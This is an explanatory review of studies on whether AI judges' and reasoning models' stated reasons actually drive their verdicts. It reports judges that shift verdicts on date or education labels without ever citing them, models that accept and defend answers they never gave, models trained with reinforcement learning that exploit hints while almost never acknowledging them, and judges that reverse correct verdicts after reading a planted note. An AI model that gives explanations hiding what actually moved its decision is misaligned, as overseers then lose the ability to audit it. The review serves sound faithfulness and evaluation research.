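For HelpSteer3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three experts into a single explanation. The other two test sets record only which answer won, so Gemini was told the winner and wrote a justification. Gemini, which was also one of the judges, then graded every judge's reasons, including its own, against these references.

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, followed by GPT-5's reasoning version at 11.7%. On one of the sets for which Gemini had written the justifications, the figures were 1.6% and 6.9%. A model is likely to agree with points it would have made anyway, and it may also grade its own style leniently. Gemini's lead may therefore be overstated, but its high rank is probably deserved, because it was also among the strongest models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which used human comments and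 a different model for the matching.

People checked Gemini's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and mostly agreed with it (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests Gemini can tell whether two explanations match. The check didn't cover whether the reference reasons were right or how Gemini grades its own explanations.

Another problem is that Gemini wrote its justifications already knowing which answer had won. It was instructed to support the recorded choice and, if it found no important difference, to justify the choice by tone, brevity or formatting. If people preferred an answer only because it was longer, Gemini would still look for a more respectable reason. A judge that guessed the same reason would pass, while one that correctly named length would fail.

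The measured rate of unsound reasons also depends heavily on the method used to measure it. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found unsound reasons behind 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which compared critiques with the experts' own comments and set a different threshold for agreement, reports 26% for the same model, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Rankings of models measured by the same method are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

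Judging critiques without reference reasons can be even worse. The same researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and asked models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time on its own and 92% of the time when the method compared each critique's main points with the experts'. For GPT-5 mini, the comparison raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

### Valid reasons that the list leaves out

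Expert lists can also omit good reasons. In another HelpSteer3 comparison, a user claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Both answers discussed Geoffrey Howe, a minister in Thatcher's government. One expert noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous when it split the comments into points. As a judge, GPT-5 criticized one answer for overlooking Douglas Hurd, and this reason matched nothing on the list.

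GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other three reasons matched the three expert points, and rationale consistency doesn't penalize extra reasons. The training reward can penalize them. The unmatched reason came second in GPT-5's list, so average precision would be (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81 instead of 1. A judge trained with this reward learns to rank such reasons lower or leave them out.

A more systematic gap comes from the instructions for splitting the comments, which limited GPT-5 to concrete, fixable problems and so left many points about an answer's strengths off the list. The omission matters little when the issue is a wrong dose or a missing product name. But a reader may prefer a story for its voice, and a judge that cited the voice would get no credit unless an expert had described the other story's voice as a fault.

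Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that a reason can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method does without reference reasons and scores a judge's argument on three properties:

quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

Soundness measures whether the judge's claims about the answers are accurate and its conclusions follow. Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the judge addresses. Support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a judge can't make up for false claims by addressing more differences.

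Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments of each pair of answers. When all eight reached the correct verdict, they trained the judge to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst-argued. Such a set provides no signal for training on verdicts alone. The trained judge's reasons moved closer to the experts', and average precision rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although the training never used expert reasons. The method still needs a language model to list the important differences, and that model can also overlook some.

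### People's explanations of their own choices

Experts can also be wrong about why they preferred an answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two well-known psychology experiments. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and they instead described differences in the stockings. In a 2005 experiment on what psychologists call choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped the faces that people had just chosen. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise explained in detail why they had chosen a face they hadn't chosen.

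Wu repeated the swap with AI answers. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. Raters objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

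Some of the raters who failed to object were not inventing reasons. In 21% of cases, the explanation drew on the answer the rater had rejected. In another 34.5%, it drew on the answer the rater had chosen, perhaps because the rater wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. A further 35.5% of explanations were too vague to trace to either answer. The participants were crowdworkers, and experts who write detailed comments may notice more.

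The reasons experts list can be valid even if they aren't what moved the experts. If an expert faults an ad for leaving out the product's name, anyone can check that the name is missing, and the fault is real whatever the expert's motive. The bigger problem is that the list can omit reasons that did influence the experts. An expert who prefers longer answers without realizing it won't list length as a reason. A judge could share that preference, cite only the faults the experts cited, and still get a perfect score.

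### Learning to recite approved reasons

Some language models can also defend a verdict they never gave. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its original reasons were still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time when its first reply had been only a letter, with no reasons. Six of the fifteen models caught nearly every false claim in both cases.

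Rewarding good reasons doesn't rule out this kind of after-the-fact defense. The combined reward compares the verdict with the experts' choice and the reasons with the experts' list, but it doesn't test whether the verdict depends on the reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a training experiment in which a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had just written. Rewarding the verdict as well discourages such contradictions, but a judge can also avoid them by fitting its reasons to a verdict it has already reached. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that better explanations don't establish how a judge decides.

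## Testing whether stated reasons are the ones that moved the verdict

To test whether a judge decides on the reasons it gives, a researcher changes one feature of the comparison, runs the judge again and checks whether the explanation mentions that feature. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions the feature | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict moves | Open reliance | Hidden reliance |
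| Verdict doesn't move | Idle mention | Apparent independence |

Hidden reliance is the worst outcome for a developer who reads explanations to learn which cues a judge responds to. Open reliance is more honest, but a verdict that depends on an extrinsic cue is still a poor training signal. An idle mention can be innocent, as when a judge notes that an answer is long and adds that this doesn't matter. It can also be a stated reason that did not affect the verdict. If a judge praises an answer's clear explanation but still prefers the answer after someone garbles that explanation, clarity did not decide the verdict.

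If removing a feature leaves the verdict unchanged, that doesn't prove the feature had no influence. Suppose answer B leads by 2 on a log-odds scale and its padding contributes 0.5 of that. Cutting the padding lowers B's chance of winning from 88% to 82%, so one verdict before the cut and one after will probably match. Scores or repeated verdicts would reveal the drop.

### Judges that leave out the label

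In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt included an invented label for each text, such as a statement that it was written in 2025 or 1950. Other labels gave the source of the text or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judge again.

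They report two measures:

verdict shift = how often the first text wins with one label − how often it wins with the labels swapped

acknowledgement rate = share of explanations that mention the label

In one case from an earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. The model never mentioned the dates in its explanations, and justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

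The table shows the effect of the date labels on five of the six judges.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Acknowledged | Shift, stories | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

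The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates.

Nearly half of Gemma's explanations of factual verdicts mentioned the dates, yet the verdicts still shifted by 37 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't correct for it. The explanations of the verdicts that changed may not have mentioned the dates at all, because the acknowledgement rate covers all explanations and enough verdicts stayed the same to account for every mention.

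Sometimes the figures are enough to show that explanations omitted a cue that changed the verdict. On stories, labels describing the authors as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 74 points, so at least 74 of the 100 verdicts changed. Only 26 of the 200 explanations (13%) mentioned education. Even if those 26 all belonged to different pairs with changed verdicts, at least 48 changed verdicts would have no mention of education in either explanation.

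Some explanations mentioned ethnicity labels that had little or no effect on the verdicts. The labels appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations of factual verdicts but shifted those verdicts by only 3 points. They appeared in 25% of Gemma's explanations and didn't shift its verdicts at all. A developer who searched explanations for sensitive words would have flagged these two judges for relying on ethnicity and missed GPT-4o's reliance on dates.

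With 100 pairs, a shift of 30 points could easily be 20 or 40 in a larger sample, and the small shifts for gender may be chance. The output format also put the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. Dates can also be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. A judge could reasonably take that into account, but it should then cite the date.

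### Current judges

These six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and the average effect of labels on marks was small in Popov's tests of current judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested a presentation cue on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations and source names, so the right verdict was a tie. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, Claude 51% and DeepSeek 47%.

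Unlike GPT-4o with the dates, these judges mentioned the cue. Zhao and colleagues ran a keyword search on explanations for verdicts that favored the cited version, and every one contained words about sources or citations. However, the explanations described the cue as a merit that made the answer better supported or easier to verify.

Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the display separately, which provides a check on that reason. GPT-5.5 chose the version with only source names over the plain version 59% of the time. When the added text was only the evidence, GPT-5.5 never chose it, and preferred the plain version 84% of the time. If support for the answer had been the reason, the evidence should have helped at least as much as the names. The explanations therefore seem to identify the right part of the answer but give the wrong reason for its appeal.

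GPT-5.5 also mentioned sources or citations in 96.5% of its explanations for ties on the same questions, so its mentions are almost no evidence of whether the cue moved the verdict. Mentions were more informative for DeepSeek, because they appeared in only 16% of its explanations for ties.

Longer transcripts can reveal more about why a judge reached its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that can run code and query databases to check another AI agent's work. In one example, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database and passed the work. The researchers then added a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved, but failed the work.

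Across four judges and five sets of tasks, such notes led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. A panel of three language models sorted these reversals by cause. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge stated the right conclusion and then sided with the note, a contradiction that anyone reading the transcript could spot. In the rest, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating early, which is harder to detect from the explanation alone.

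A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced how often Sonnet 4.6 reversed correct verdicts, from 18% to 5%. The warning also reduced how often the note led it to correct wrong verdicts, from 30% to 12%.

### Hint tests on models' own answers

Researchers developed this kind of test on models that explain their own answers, often by writing out their reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as examples in which the correct option always had the same position. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

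Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and calculated

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all changed answers

This rate counts only cases in which the cue appeared to matter, unlike the rate for judges above. It was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Training on a flawed feedback signal can therefore teach a policy to use a cue without teaching it to mention the cue.

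Young repeated the test on twelve open models with 498 questions and found much higher rates of acknowledgment, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer only 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A developer who reads only a judge's final justification may therefore miss cues that the judge acknowledged in its reasoning.

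The exact percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models and found that they were less likely to report following a preference when it appeared in a tool's output rather than the user's message, and when it was implied rather than stated.

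### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a vast number of internal calculations, and a few sentences can't list every influence. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still accurately describe other influences on the answer.

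They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer then changed, the model had been using the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that reasoning that didn't mention the hint could carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to stress the facts that favor the suggested option.

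In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the omissions came from limited space. But if the model mentioned the hint in just 13% of its explanations, independently each time, it would already have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. A developer usually reads one explanation, so the rate per explanation is more relevant. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were in metadata or visual marks.

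The objection shows that the hint test can't determine whether a whole explanation is false. This matters less to a developer who wants to know whether reading explanations would expose a particular cue, since leaving the cue out hides it whatever the reason for the omission.

Hints are also artificial, and models might be more open about what drives their answers in ordinary reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, but also that models can keep reasoning long after settling on an answer.

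Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences on more realistic decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. The researchers then had a model edit each application to add or remove a factor, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the factor.

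Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said in the other that good credit outweighed the debt. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

That percentage may overstate how much the model concealed. If 10% of all decisions changed and the net effect was 3.7 points, the other 6.3 points would be changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Many of these could be chance, in which case the model would have had no reason to cite religion. Still, the search has a practical advantage over hint tests because nobody has to name the cues in advance, and developers could use it on AI judges.

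### Predicting behavior from an explanation

The reverse test starts from the explanation and asks whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. This is called counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in two steps. The reader first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. The reader then sees the explanation and predicts again. The value of the explanation is

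gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison is necessary because some behavior is easy to predict even without the explanation. The reader can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

In the earlier example, the judge chose the padded answer B and gave its clearer explanation as the reason. A reader who believes that reason will predict that B still wins without the padding. If the judge picks A once the padding is removed, the stated reason has misled the reader.

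*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example involving Gemma 3 27B. A function called randomNum(max, min) multiplied a random fraction by the first number, rounded down and added the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said they ran from 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

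An AI investigator, not Gemma, found that explanation by trying different edits, at a cost of roughly one or two dollars per behavior. Results for models' own explanations are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations by leading models helped readers predict the models' behavior across seven domains. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations of two untrained Qwen models. They suggest the tasks may explain the difference, since the positive result came from classifying structured data, while they studied unusual behavior in open-ended conversations.

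### Training models to give faithful reasons

Developers can train a model to mention a hint only when the hint changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that one such method, by Hase and Potts, gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Training on a single kind of cue may teach a model little about other cues.

Karvonen and colleagues used more varied examples, taken from thousands of investigations like the one on randomNum. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. They then tested the models on posts from the Reddit forum about bad behavior, with the user's opinion added. The training included no examples of this kind.

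Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't, so its accuracy rose from 50% to about 86%. A much larger Qwen model improved only slightly on this test.

Training the models to explain their answers in their own words worked less well. The table shows how often each explanation attributed the answer to the user's opinion.

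| Source of the explanation | Opinion had changed the answer | Opinion had not changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcripts | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model learned to cite the opinion as an influence whether or not it had affected the verdict. A test that counts acknowledgements only when the opinion changed the verdict would miss this problem and show a large improvement, from 1% to 84%. A developer who trains for acknowledgement therefore also has to penalize false acknowledgements. The larger model learned, to some extent, to distinguish cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't.

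On new behaviors, the trained models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weaker language models predict what would happen but made stronger ones less accurate.

The yes-or-no training succeeded, but it may not have taught the models to introspect. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same data about one of the two. The other model then predicted as well as the model described in the data. Both may have learned only facts about that model's behavior, which any observer could learn.

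### Evidence from activations

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that none of the behavioral studies it reviews examined models' internal representations. Activations could in principle reveal an influence that a model's explanation leaves out.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's activations: one that answers questions about them, one that describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change the model's behavior, with or without a tool's output. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually included both the feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. When the edit did change the behavior, only 0.6% of the descriptions from the second tool contained an explicit causal link between the two.

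This result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded methods that change activations because these come close to running the experiment whose result the tool is supposed to predict, but a developer has no reason to exclude them. When Xu and colleagues added or subtracted a cue's direction inside a judge, its scores changed, which is much stronger evidence of the cue's influence than finding it represented in the activations. A developer who knows a cue's direction could combine this intervention with a check of the written explanation to identify hidden reliance on that cue.

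### Making the verdict depend on the reasons

A developer can have judges give their reasons before their verdict, instead of testing their explanations afterwards. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models write notes on each summary, with quotations, before giving any verdict. The judges then scored the summaries from the notes alone, which they could not revise.

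The researchers tested this on pairs of summaries with the same content. They showed each judge false author labels, then revealed the true ones. When asked for a direct verdict, judges changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to reason through a list of criteria made little difference, but with fixed notes they changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. Without labels, the judges with fixed notes called most pairs a tie. Ties were correct for these pairs, so the test doesn't show whether those judges could still recognize a better summary.

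Zhao and colleagues tested pairs in which one answer had better support and the other had citations. Two annotators both preferred the better-supported answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Under the strictest instructions to ignore presentation, GPT-5.5 called 98% of these comparisons a tie. Under a milder instruction to ignore citation formatting, it still chose the better-supported answer 99% of the time. On a separate set of closely matched pairs, the same milder instruction reduced its choices of the slightly worse, cited answer from 50.5% to zero. Naming the cue to ignore can therefore work, at least for GPT-5.5 and citation formatting.

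Another method splits the work between two calls to the judge. The first call turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, without citations or source names. The second call sees only the task and the two records, so it can't respond directly to a citation display. With this method, all three commercial judges called every pair with identical content a tie. When one answer was better supported, they picked it at least 97% of the time.

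The guarantee covers only the second call. The first call still includes the citations, which could lead it to record more gaps for the plain answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call may do part of the judging, and they consider the method a tool for audits rather than routine use. It costs five to six times as much as a single call. A developer can test the first call separately by adding citations to an answer and checking whether the record changes.
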